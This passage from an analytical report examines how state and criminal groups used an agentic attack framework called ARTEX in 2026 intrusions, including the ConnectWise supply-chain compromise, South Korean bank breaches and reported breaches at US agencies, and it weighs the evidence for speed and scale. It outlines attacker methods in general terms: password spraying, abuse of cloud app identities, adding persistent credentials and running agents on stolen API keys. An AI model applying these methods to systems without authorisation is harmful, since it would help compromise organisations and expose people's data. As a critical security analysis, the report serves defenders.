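Investigators can name users more confidently when they can connect ARTEX to an actual intrusion. On 25 November, Microsoft listed six groups that had abused it: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for Chinese groups and "Sleet" for North Korean ones, while "Storm" followed by a number is a temporary name for a group it is still working to identify. The list therefore includes two Chinese and two North Korean groups, which Fadilpašić (2026) emphasised in *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*.

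The two Storm groups appear to have different motives. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes Storm-0940's attack through the software company ConnectWise as the work of a state, and Greig reports that Microsoft attributed it to Chinese state-backed attackers. Storm-3358 is after money. It began using ARTEX against financial organisations in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026).

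CrowdStrike names another Chinese user, Vapor Panda, a group active since 2021 that had mostly targeted governments, think tanks and the energy sector. KIberblick reports CrowdStrike's view that the group probably adopted ARTEX to break into more organisations faster, not because it had been given a new mission. Security companies name groups independently, so Vapor Panda may overlap with one or more of Microsoft's six groups.

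State-backed groups can afford to develop their own software but still use a free program from the internet. One likely reason is that it saves time. Another is that custom software can help investigators identify its maker, while a tool with thousands of users provides much less evidence of who used it. A group can also abandon a public tool without losing years of work.

Amazon's researchers found several groups with links to China using ARTEX, including some engaged in ordinary crime. In a report that Greig summarises, they describe a large operation to steal the keys that customers use to access AI models. The thieves used the stolen keys to run agents that searched for more keys. This gets around two obstacles to using a framework without its own model, because someone else pays for the tokens and the requests appear to the company supplying the model to come from a legitimate customer.

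Theft of this kind was common before ARTEX. The security company Rapid7 (2026) studied the market for criminal AI services and found that free tools and stolen access to legitimate AI services were often the default at the low-priced end. Sellers of more expensive services claim to run them on their own systems, which would make them less dependent on the large AI companies. Rapid7 treats the advertised prices as only a rough guide because fraud and rebranding are frequent in this market.

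### Beginners

There is less public evidence for the FBI's warning about inexperienced attackers than there is about established groups. None of the groups on Microsoft's list is known to be made up of beginners. This may be partly because security companies name groups that they can recognise from one intrusion to the next, and a beginner who tries ARTEX for a week is unlikely to be named.

Criminal forums provide some evidence about less experienced users. Flashpoint (2026), a company that monitors these forums, tracked more than 22 million illicit discussions of AI in the first half of 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) describes them as posts that mentioned criminal AI toolkits. AI is clearly an everyday subject among criminals, but the number of posts doesn't measure how many people use the tools, because one person can write hundreds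 of posts, and a post may be an advertisement, a question or a boast. The period also ended before ARTEX attracted much attention, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many beginners have taken it up.

Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI tools widen cyber attack threat, Flashpoint warns* that Flashpoint had already judged in spring that AI was lowering the barrier to some kinds of attack, especially the discovery and analysis of vulnerabilities. This claim is narrower than the FBI's because finding vulnerabilities is only one part of an intrusion. Frameworks such as ARTEX could also help with the later parts.

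Forum users seem to prefer ready-made tools. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* concluded that most attackers were not trying to build their own hacking platforms, because existing models and tools were cheaper, faster and more reliable. A free framework that works with almost any model is an obvious choice for such attackers.

But forum research probably exaggerates the share of beginners among criminals. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) found that most people who discuss AI on forums are fairly unsophisticated, while more capable attackers leave far fewer traces. Flashpoint also sees criminals moving out of public view by running models privately with the safety restrictions removed. Lists of named groups, meanwhile, leave out most beginners. The FBI's warning about unskilled attackers is plausible, but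 neither forum research nor these lists can show how often such attackers break into systems.

In August 2026, before most of the reports on ARTEX appeared, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and domestic intelligence service said that increasingly capable AI models would worsen the cyber threat, according to *Behörden warnen vor wachsender KI-Cybergefahr* (2026). That forecast was about AI in general, but the BSI later warned about attack frameworks specifically. *CISA warnt vor KI-Angriffsframeworks* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the BSI, the FBI and CERT-EU (the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions) as having issued such warnings before CISA's alert.

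Attacks on small businesses and town councils may well increase, but that alone would not prove beginners were responsible, because cheap agents make such targets worth trying for experienced groups too.

### Whether developers should publish such tools

Defenders have good reasons to want these frameworks. An organisation that attackers will probe with AI agents can learn a lot by doing the same to itself first, and many cannot afford to hire a human team more than once a year. Waisman argued after the 2025 campaign that traditional penetration testing was no longer enough and that defenders had to "meet automation with automation". XBOW would profit if they did, but the argument doesn't depend on that. It supports giving defenders access to such tools, which doesn't require making the code public, since XBOW sells them without doing so.

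Outsiders can also study open code, which helps defenders. Joensen set up ARTEX as an attacker might, pointed it at Baldur's own domain and showed that decoys could lead it to waste effort attacking itself. Such tests can reveal a framework's weaknesses before defenders face it in an intrusion. Public copies also tend to share recognisable features, such as the icon that made the console counts possible. Researchers would have had more trouble tracking a private tool that only a few groups had.

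A tester with permission to examine one company could end up attacking another. In Joensen's test, ARTEX was quick to consider companies that merely resembled the target, and an old internet record can lead an agent to a machine that now belongs to someone else. Publishing a framework for authorised testing therefore carries some risk even when the people who download it mean well.

The main objection to publishing these tools is that the developer cannot choose who uses them. Telling users to test only with permission could not stop anyone from running HexStrike or ARTEX. The harm also falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision to publish. A large bank may be able to test itself with ARTEX and fix what it finds, but a small school district is unlikely to have anyone who can.

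Publication probably helps some attackers more than others. If Waisman is right that major states have private systems, they could have automated attacks without ARTEX, though perhaps at greater expense. Criminals who cannot build a framework gain much more, as do defenders who cannot afford a commercial product. Nobody has measured which of these two groups has benefited more.

Developers can share a tool without publishing it. They can give it to selected testers, sell it to customers whose identity they have checked, or run it on their own servers and cut off users who break the rules. Each option excludes some honest users, and none is completely secure. For years, criminals have used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating attacks, despite its maker's checks on buyers. Still, these controls give a developer some influence over how the tool is used later,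 which ARTEX's developer largely gave up by publishing the code.

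## What documented intrusions show about speed and scale

Evidence about the frameworks' speed has to come from investigated intrusions, because counts of consoles and forum posts show only how far the frameworks have spread. CISA has disclosed little about the incidents it handled at US government bodies, so most of the usable detail comes from companies, banks and the security firms that examined the attacks on them.

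CISA's claim is about both speed and scale. An attack is faster if the intruder needs less time to get from choosing a target to controlling it, and has greater scale if the same attackers can go after more organisations. One can increase without the other, and it is not always clear which one the published figures measure.

### The attack through ConnectWise

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, which manage the computer systems of many smaller businesses. One of its products, Cloud Backup (formerly SkyKick), backs up customers' Microsoft 365 data, so it needs standing permission to access each customer's tenant. An attacker who takes over the product's credentials gets the same access.

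On 21 October, Microsoft attributed such a takeover to the Chinese state-aligned group Storm-0940. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations in the four days up to 14 October. Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed attempts. No guess succeeded, according to a Russian-language account, *Трёх часов хватило до захвата облака. Microsoft раскрыла операцию Storm-0940* (Antipov, 2026).

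The next day, the group used AI agents and the same servers to attack ConnectWise. It gained control of the identities of several ConnectWise cloud applications and used them to sign in to customers' tenants. Customers had approved the applications' access in advance, so the group didn't need a user's password or a person to confirm the login. In some tenants, the agents also explored the directory, added their own credentials and changed who held privileged roles. Those credentials and role changes can remain in effect after the ConnectWise application has lost its access.

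Accounts of ConnectWise's response differ slightly on dates. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) reports that the company found unauthorised access to the application credentials on 14 October. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports suspicious activity on the company's network on 15 October and says it discovered the misused identities on 17 October. Both say the company shut down the affected services after the discovery, and EconoTimes and others date the shutdown to 17 October, two or three days after the first sign of trouble. The agents may have worked in minutes, but how long they had also depended on how long people took to understand what was happening.

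### Attempted sign-ins and actual access

Two versions of the FBI's flash on ARTEX differ on whether an intruder got into the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations or only tried to. In a copy dated 13 November, the FBI wrote that the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". The text in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which the local news site published six days later, has "attempted sign-ins" in place of "enabled access".

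The second wording is right, because the number comes from Microsoft's report of 21 October, which concerns attempts. Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, writes that Microsoft described attempts to access more than 2,250 tenants and did not disclose how many the group had compromised. Coker and EconoTimes also describe attempts. Kapko quotes a looser sentence from Microsoft, which says Storm-0940 used ARTEX to "reach" the tenants and could be misread as meaning access. The rest of JC Post's text follows the earlier copy closely, so the correction probably came from the FBI.

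The security company Huntress has published partial figures on how many attempts worked. It saw sign-in activity from the attackers' servers at more than 1,000 tenants, and at more than 300 of them the sign-in appeared to succeed. Jonathan Semon, an analyst at Huntress, told Burke that in some of those cases the ConnectWise application was not present in the tenant, so a recorded success did not always mean access. Huntress's proportion can't reliably be applied to all 2,250 tenants, because its customers may not resemble the rest.

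Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in does not by itself show that the group read or copied data, but it did find evidence of further activity in several customer environments.

Dustin Bolander, who runs a company that makes software for managing Microsoft 365, told Burke that some organisations did not yet know they had been breached and that the total would never be known. He may be right about the total, since an added credential is easy to overlook. He also said that hackers using AI were "moving 1,000 times faster", but this is a figure of speech, and no published measurement is close to it.

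### What the three-hour figure covers

In the same investigation, Microsoft found that Storm-0940 went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access in its cloud systems in under three hours, which is the best-known figure on speed. Accounts differ on how frequently this happened. Coker writes "often", EconoTimes and Antipov write "several", and the FBI writes "some intrusions". EconoTimes adds that most of the group's wider targeting failed.

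Microsoft says Storm-0940 used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations from September onwards. If several of those attacks reached privileged access within three hours and most failed, three hours is the time of the quickest successes, not an average. An organisation that the group targets should not expect to lose control within hours, but it should plan for the possibility, because a defence that takes a day to respond would fail in the cases that matter most.

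The FBI's flash attaches the same footnote to the three-hour claim and to the ConnectWise campaign, which suggests that the bureau took both from Microsoft rather than making a second measurement. Newspapers that later quoted the FBI were probably repeating a figure based on the same small set of intrusions.

Microsoft was in a good position to see these intrusions because every attempt to enter a Microsoft 365 tenant passes through its systems, which record the time, account and IP address. These records are strong evidence of when something happened but weaker evidence of what chose each step, since a sign-in looks much the same whether an agent, a script or a person sends it. Microsoft's account of what the agents did therefore involves some inference. Microsoft also sells security products, although it had little to gain from reporting that attackers had entered its own cloud service.

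### The rate of 2,900 attempts a minute

Headlines about the ConnectWise attack also cited 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. Kapko and Antipov both give this as the peak rate of the failed password guessing before 14 October. Microsoft's summary gives the same rate for the 2,250 tenants. Both phases may have peaked at that rate, or the summary may combine figures from different phases.

The 151,000 attempts averaged about 26 a minute over four days. At its peak rate, the group could have made all of them in less than an hour.

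A high rate of attempts is also poor evidence of what AI adds. Attackers have used simple scripts to guess passwords for decades, so rapid guessing does not require a language model. An agent is more likely to save time between scripted steps, for example by detecting that guessing has failed or by working out what it can do in a tenant it has just entered. Microsoft, in a passage that Burke quotes, says agents can work around the clock, including weekends and holidays, and try several routes at once. This would shorten an attack even if each action took as long as before.

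The case is stronger as evidence of scale. One group tried to enter more than 2,250 tenants within days of taking over ConnectWise's applications, but much of that reach came from ConnectWise's position as a supplier to thousands of service providers. An attacker with the same stolen identities and an ordinary script could have tried the same list of tenants. The agents probably made more difference inside the tenants the group managed to enter, where each directory was different and a person or program had to decide what to do next.

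### South Korea's financial institutions

A series of attacks on South Korean financial companies came to light on 30 September, three weeks before Microsoft's report. Park (2026) reported in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* that the attacks had affected seven companies and more than 67,000 people by 5 October. A day later, Smalley (2026) reported in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that at least 68,000 people were affected.

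Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). The data taken from Shinhan included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. These details alone are not enough to open an account, but criminals can use them to make a fraudulent call sound convincing.

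The FBI repeated the figure of about 67,000 people in its flash of 13 November, when it was already out of date. On 14 October, South Korea's Financial Services Commission had raised the count to 16 companies and about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The companies included savings banks, payment providers and cryptocurrency businesses. The Commission's figure is the better guide to the size of the breach, although the two totals are not quite comparable because one person can have records at more than one company.

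South Korean investigators found traces of ARTEX in the attacks, and authorities identified 33 internet addresses that the attackers had used. President Lee Jae Myung said that "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of the attacks, and in mid-October the commission still called the agents' involvement "suspected". The traces show that someone ran ARTEX against a bank, but they do not establish that it performed every stage of the theft or was used in all 16 cases.

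According to Coker, CrowdStrike reported in October that an attacker based in China had used ARTEX to find vulnerabilities and compromise specific services at South Korean financial organisations, and had then taken data. The FBI describes the campaign as financially motivated. Neither description implies that a government was involved.

These attacks are good evidence of breadth, since a regulator connected suspected agent attacks with 16 companies in one industry within about two weeks. That is when the cases came to light, however, and some of the break-ins may have begun earlier. The number of victims also depended on how well the companies had protected themselves. By 8 October, the commission's staff had reviewed 555 financial companies and found security deficiencies at 130. Attackers without AI could presumably have broken into some of those as well, though perhaps not so many at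 once.

### Storm-3358

Storm-3358's attacks on financial companies, which Microsoft reported on 6 November, also date from October. *Financially motivated threat cluster uses AI-enabled tools against banking sector* (Jones, 2026) describes Storm-3358 as a group based in Cambodia that attacked banks and businesses in other industries, in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. The group got in through flaws in internet-facing systems, including some that accepted files from anonymous visitors. It then installed remote-access trojans, which let an intruder control a machine from a distance.

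The case is useful mainly as an example of ordinary criminal practice. Storm-3358 combined ARTEX with conventional tools, including remote-access trojans, which have been in use for decades. A person may have operated the trojans by hand after the agents found a way in, or the agents may have installed them and carried on. Even a precise record of how long the attacks took would therefore not show how much the agents contributed.

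It is safer to count this campaign and the South Korean one separately until an investigator connects them, although both involved ARTEX and financial companies in October. Microsoft places Storm-3358 in Cambodia, whereas CrowdStrike places the attacker in the South Korean case in China. Jones also lists the attacks on South Korean banks separately, as part of the same wave.

### A credential theft in under six hours

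Google's security researchers described an earlier operation in September. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who used a framework of several agents to steal thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. Google says the attacker built and launched the operation in under six hours. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) covered the finding on 8 September.

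EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, observed the attack in the second quarter of 2026. ARTEX did not appear until July at the earliest. The attacker relied on an AI coding chatbot and routed the traffic through a victim's existing cloud environment. So at least one criminal could automate a large theft without the framework that later received most of the attention.

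Six hours is fast if it includes writing the software, since a person can take days or weeks to prepare a new attack tool. The difference between Google's six hours and Microsoft's three does not show that attacks became twice as fast between spring and autumn, because Google timed an operation that gathered credentials from many organisations, while Microsoft timed the route to privileged access at single ones. The six hours may also leave out the time spent breaking into the cloud environment that carried the traffic.

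The number of stolen credentials also doesn't show how many accounts an attacker could open. Some of the passwords may be out of date, and others may not work without a second login step.

Google published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 16 November. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google found Russian-speaking hackers had used a system called exploit_agent to carry out an attack without human help. Google's researchers added that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. An attack can be fully automated but still slow, as in Amazon's Cairn case.

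### More work for incident-response firms

Firms that help victims after a break-in see many more cases than any single investigation covers. In a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg on 30 November, *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), such firms said breaches had risen by 30 to 100 per cent. Some had begun to refuse new clients. Guy Segal of the Israeli company Sygnia realised that his firm had reached its limit when a client in Asia reported a breach on 29 October, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

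NBC News had already found organisations that could not get emergency help, according to EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026). The insurance broker Marsh recorded a sharp rise in the incidents that businesses reported, which Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) connects with advances in AI. However, Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, noted that not all security companies agreed about the strain on capacity.

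Attacks probably increased in the autumn. Responders, an insurance broker and the FBI all describe more activity, and they rely on different records. It is harder to say how much of the increase is due to AI. Calls to responders can also rise for reasons other than an increase in attacks. News of the attacks on ConnectWise and the South Korean banks probably led some companies to look for intruders they would otherwise have missed. A victim that one firm turns away will also try another, so a count of requests for help can include the same breach more than once.

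A single attack on a supplier can also create a great deal of work. After the shutdown on 17 October, ConnectWise ran sessions every two hours, day and night, showing partners how to check their customers' tenants. Its chief technology officer told Burke that it had done this for "literally thousands of partners". Many of those checks probably found nothing, but some organisations presumably wanted outside help, and Sygnia reached its limit less than two weeks later. Part of the pressure on responders in late October may therefore have come from this one intrusion.

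CrowdStrike documented activity aimed at more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, and Switzerland has confirmed its first cases. Such reports help establish where attackers are active, but they don't measure how many break-ins succeeded, because some targeted organisations may never have been breached.

### Why a typical intrusion remains unmeasured

An increase in the number of breaches does not show how fast each one happened. Suppose a group used to break into ten companies a month, spending ten hours on each. With agents working in parallel, it now breaks into twenty, still spending ten hours on each. Responders would see twice as many breaches from the group, but each victim would have as much time to react as before. The total would also double if a second group began breaking into ten companies a month without AI. The rise of 30 to 100 per cent is compatible with either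 explanation, and with a real gain in speed.

The individual cases have a different weakness, a bias toward fast and successful attacks. Security companies publish what is new or alarming, and an attack that took three hours is more newsworthy than one that took three weeks. They rarely write up attacks in which the agents made no progress and stopped. Most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, and the cryptocurrency campaign that Check Point reported earned the attacker nothing, but these failures came to light only because the researchers were already studying the attackers.

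The published figures also lack a baseline, because they give only the times with ARTEX. To find out how much time the tool saved Storm-0940, an investigator would need to know how long the group took over similar targets before it had ARTEX. The group has been active since 2021, so such records may exist. Human intruders can also be quick, especially when they begin with a valid password, so three hours may be a large improvement for a group that used to take days but no improvement for a very skilled one.

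Microsoft judged that six groups used ARTEX "to accelerate their existing workflows". This is plausible, since the groups kept using it and agents clearly do some tasks faster than people, but Microsoft's description gives no figure for the time saved. Halving the time needed for reconnaissance would barely shorten an attack in which the group spends most of its time waiting for an employee to log in.

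A useful measurement would include every intrusion that a large responder handled in a given period, even the slow ones, and time each between the same starting and finishing points. The responder could then compare attacks that involved a framework with those that did not, grouping them by the attackers' experience and the strength of the victims' defenses. This would still omit attacks that failed before anyone called for help. Microsoft could fill part of that gap from its sign-in records, which include failed attempts.

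## What is known about the attacks on US government agencies

CISA has published almost nothing about these attacks, although it handles intrusions at many government bodies and could compare those that involved a framework with those that did not. The public information consists of one sentence in CISA's alert, another in the FBI's announcement, short statements from some of the victims, and press reports that rely heavily on anonymous officials.

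### What CISA and the FBI reported

In its one sentence on the attacks, CISA reported "numerous incidents" as of November 2026 at critical infrastructure organisations, federal civilian agencies, and state, local, tribal and territorial governments. It did not give the number of incidents, the names of the victims or the extent of the damage. It named five tools but did not link any of them to an incident. CISA also did not blame any country, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026). Greig reported that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had hit.

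"Numerous" incidents could mean twenty or several hundred. Federal law defines "incident" to include events that only threaten a system as well as successful break-ins, so some of CISA's cases may have ended before the intruder gained access. An incident can also involve a framework even if a person did most of the work.

CISA's statement about federal agencies covers only the "Federal Civilian Executive Branch", a term that a 2021 executive order defined to exclude the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. It also excludes the federal courts, which belong to the judicial branch. Greig mentions breaches at the CIA, the Pentagon and the courts alongside CISA's statement, but CISA was probably not referring to them.

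The FBI's announcement of 5 December, which covers campaigns since at least October, lists government and law enforcement among the targets. Its title refers to attacks on the US government, but the text does not separate American victims from foreign ones. The FBI wrote that the campaigns were "targeting" these organisations, a word that can include failed attempts. Skinner noted that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests or charges.

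The December announcement's reference to law enforcement is new. The FBI's flash of 13 November listed ten sectors in which attackers had used ARTEX, including government, defence and the legal industry, but not law enforcement. A week later, CNN reported an apparent breach of the FBI's crime database. The FBI may have had that breach in mind, but it did not say so, and attacks on police forces abroad would fit the description equally well.

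### The CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department

On 4 December, *The New York Times* reported that hackers linked to China had most likely used ARTEX to break into the FBI's National Crime Information Center, systems at the Agriculture Department and an intelligence system used by the CIA. IANS and YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) both summarise the report. These are the best-supported links between a US agency and one of the tools CISA named, but they come from anonymous officials. As of that evening, none of the agencies had publicly confirmed who was responsible.

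The most detailed accounts concern an unclassified system that the CIA shares with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies. Both use it to analyse public and commercial material such as news and satellite imagery. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites a source who said that the exposure was limited and that the hackers had not reached classified networks. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites one person who confirmed the breach and another who said that the disruption was over. A CIA official quoted in *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (Inquisitr, 2026) also said that the agency had resolved the problem.

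Unclassified information can still be valuable to a foreign government. Ben Bernstein of Huntress told Starks that an intruder who can see what analysts search for learns about US intelligence priorities and blind spots. Bernstein added that such systems are hard to secure because they have to stay open to the public internet.

Starks does not mention an AI tool. Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*, traces the ARTEX claim to the *Times* and Nextgov, a news site that covers government technology. ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) noted on 25 November that neither the CIA nor ODNI had confirmed the claim. The officials who spoke to the *Times* in December repeated it, but they are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether they are new sources.

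The National Crime Information Center is a database that police across the country use to look up fugitives, among other things. CNN reported on 20 November, citing people briefed on the case, that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of it. YAC News writes that the bureau has made no public statement about the database, but Greig writes that the FBI "said" it was investigating. Both accounts may be partly right. According to Starks, FBI director Kash Patel declined to discuss the hack, citing an ongoing investigation, which comes close to acknowledging that the FBI is investigating it.

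The Agriculture Department confirmed on 20 November that a cyber threat had forced it to take farm payment applications offline. The link to ARTEX again comes from the officials who spoke to the *Times*. Of the three cases, this one most clearly fits CISA's category of federal civilian agencies, though CISA has not said whether it included the case.

### How strong the evidence is

According to YAC News, the officials gave three reasons for suspecting China: the use of ARTEX, other forensic details and the choice of targets. The use of ARTEX is weak evidence of who was responsible, because Chinese, North Korean and criminal groups have all used it. Investigators with good records could still be fairly sure that ARTEX was used, because the FBI says that ARTEX attacks may leave the word "artex" in file names or in the labels that programs send when they contact a website. Neither summary of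 the *Times* report describes the traces that persuaded the officials.

SpyCloud, a security company in Texas, found that activity on a server the hackers seemed to be renting matched the working day in China. This supports the officials' view, but Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines are in the same time zone. The agents could have worked through the night, so the pattern, if it is meaningful, probably reflects when people were directing them.

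The officials described the hackers only as affiliated with China and did not say whether they worked for a ministry, the army or a private contractor. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that Beijing opposed the use of cybersecurity issues "to smear China".

The *Times* also reported that nobody yet knew how serious the breaches were, or whether they went beyond the opportunistic probing seen in earlier campaigns. Officials and researchers told the newspaper that Chinese hackers rarely get into so many places at the same time. AI agents that work on many targets in parallel could explain so many breaches at once. But the breaches may not have happened at the same time, even though they came to light within a few days of one another, because agencies tend to look harder for intruders once one of them has found one.

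### The Treasury and the College Board

Otto wrote on 1 December that breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board "have all been linked" to agentic offensive frameworks, but did not say who had linked them. The reports in the *Times* and Nextgov support including the CIA, but the basis for including the Treasury and the College Board is weaker or missing.

For the Treasury, Otto links to an earlier article, Otto (2026), *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the Treasury bureau that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions. On 24 November it announced that someone had gained unauthorised access to "a limited subset of its systems" and that it had taken some of them offline as a precaution. FinCEN did not disclose how the intruder got in, how long the intrusion lasted or who was behind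 it. The earlier article does not mention any AI tool, and describes as unclear the incident's relationship to the CIA breach, which became public the same day.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*, reports that FinCEN had not disclosed what information the attackers might have accessed. Greig quotes no one who connects FinCEN with ARTEX and mentions the tool only when discussing the CIA. A FinCEN spokesperson told Greig that the FBI and CISA were taking part in the investigation, but both agencies help with many kinds of intrusion, so their involvement does not link the attack to ARTEX. The spokesperson also said investigators had found no evidence of a breach in the bureau's databases of bank reports and company owners.

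Otto may know of evidence that neither article reported, but unless it is published, there is no good reason to count the Treasury among the victims of these tools. The two breaches became public on the same Tuesday, so a summary written a week later could easily have merged them.

The College Board is a private non-profit that runs the SAT, a university admissions test, so its breach is not evidence about government agencies. Otto links to a separate CyberScoop report whose URL includes "ARTEX", which suggests CyberScoop had already connected the breach to that tool. Otto's summary does not give the evidence for the connection.

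### Other federal breaches

Greig's article on the CISA alert also lists breaches at the departments of Justice, Defense and Transportation, and at the US courts. Greig writes that CISA's advisory "comes amid" these incidents but does not claim a causal link. CISA has not provided a list of victims, and readers could mistake the article's list for one.

For the Justice Department case, Greig links to a report on an attack on the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which is part of the department. That report connects the attack with Qilin ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. The use of ransomware does not show how the attackers got in, so they could have used AI agents at an earlier stage. Without evidence that they did, it is more sensible to treat this as an ordinary ransomware case.

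Greig links to an ABC News report of a Defense Department breach that exposed sensitive data on three million people. That figure reflects how much data the system held and is not evidence of how the attackers worked. Nextgov has reported that officials suspect Iran of a series of cyberattacks on the military. The series may not include this breach, and even if it does, Iranian hackers could download ARTEX or Cairn as easily as anyone else.

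*Politico* reported the attack on the Transportation Department on 14 October, and another attack disrupted the federal bankruptcy courts the same month. Greig does not link either attack to an agentic framework. Both fall within the period the FBI describes, but many attacks took place in October, and most attackers do not need AI agents to break into a poorly protected system.

### State and local governments and critical infrastructure

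CISA's claim about state, local, tribal and territorial governments is even harder to check because CISA named none of them. Greig's outlet, The Record, reported on 20 November that a cyber incident had affected computer systems at the West Virginia Legislature. The headline gives no cause or culprit. The month and type of organisation match CISA's claim, but that is not enough to count the incident as one of its cases.

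The attack on ConnectWise may also have affected small governments, since many towns and school districts hire outside companies to run their computers. If so, CISA's incidents could include many organisations that attackers reached through a single supplier and did not target individually. CISA has not said whether this happened.

Slightly more is known about attacks on private companies. According to Greig, Google has seen Cairn used in intrusions at US aerospace companies. The US government counts defence manufacturers as critical infrastructure, so some of these companies may belong in CISA's third category. Google's finding links one of the five tools to an American industry, which CISA's alert does not do.

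### Outages that were not attacks

In November, several large outages in the United States affected Microsoft platforms and systems at the Agriculture Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). Skinner reports that officials blamed most of them on technical problems. Starks describes a growing consensus that the rush to patch software flaws found by AI had contributed to the outages, while administration officials said that cyberattacks did not directly cause them.

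AI may have played a part even if there was no attack. When researchers use AI to find many more flaws, software makers release more updates, and organisations have to install them quickly. That leaves less time to test each one, and an update can stop a program from working or conflict with another update.

Coverage of the NSA shows how outages can be confused with intrusions. In the article on the CIA breach, Starks lists the NSA in a series of "intrusions affecting U.S. security agencies". But the link he gives leads to a CyberScoop article about outages and resilience, and The Record described the NSA's problems as "internal network disruptions". Without other evidence of a break-in, Skinner's account is safer to rely on.

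Skinner includes the Agriculture Department among the agencies affected by the outages, but the department also reported a cyber incident. Counting outages would be a poor way to estimate the number of attacks, since a system can go down because of a fault, because an intruder damaged it or because its owner switched it off to keep an intruder out. The public sees the same error page in each case. FinCEN switched off some of its own systems, and Canada's government warned on 30 November that it might do the same with some public websites.

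### Why agencies withhold details, and what it costs

Patel cited an ongoing investigation, which is a common and often good reason to withhold details. An agency that publishes its findings also shows the intruders what it has missed. They may still have a second way in, such as the credentials Storm-0940 added to some tenants in the ConnectWise case, and could use it or destroy evidence before investigators find it.

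Another reason for CISA to be discreet is that it relies on victims to report attacks, and a city or water company may hesitate to do so if it expects to be named in an alert. CISA's spokesperson is not reported to have given a reason for the agency's discretion. Congress tried to reduce such worries with a 2015 law, also abbreviated CISA, that protects companies when they share cyber threat information with the government, partly by exempting that information from public records requests. IANS reports that Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee have called for the law to be extended.

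Early statements can also be wrong. The Justice Department had to correct its August announcement of a case against a Chinese contractor, YAC News reports. Hackers had used the contractor's tools to target the Senate and the Federal Reserve but had not broken into either. The FBI seems to have made a similar correction to the ConnectWise passage of its ARTEX flash. An agency that has just had to correct itself may well prefer to say less.

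These are good reasons to withhold names and technical details during an investigation, but weaker reasons to withhold totals. CISA could publish the number of incidents per month, or the share in which the attackers gained privileged access, without identifying anyone. Other governments have been a little more open. Switzerland's cyber agency said its first confirmed cases affected organisations in at least two sectors, and The Record reports that the European Commission has confirmed a cyberattack that used AI.

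Without such figures, the warnings are harder to use. The head of IT for a small county can't tell from CISA's alert how many counties attackers have hit, which would help when asking for a larger budget. Security teams can't tell which of CISA's recommended measures failed, because they can't check which ones the victims already had in place. Researchers can't tell whether the attacks are becoming more frequent, because "numerous" is not a figure they can compare with later ones.

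Journalists and anonymous officials have supplied some of the missing information. The officials may be right about ARTEX and China, but they choose what to disclose, and outsiders cannot examine their evidence. Mistakes can also spread quickly when there is no official list to check them against. For example, someone who read only Otto's article of 1 December would think that the Treasury breach had an established link to these tools.

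## Whether the tools change methods or only speed

CISA advises keeping to established defences because, it claims, agentic offensive frameworks change neither attackers' methods nor "the vulnerabilities they target".

People who call these tools new may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that agents use techniques no attacker has used before, that agents find flaws nobody knew about, or that the tools bring in attackers and victims who would otherwise not have been involved.

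### Techniques

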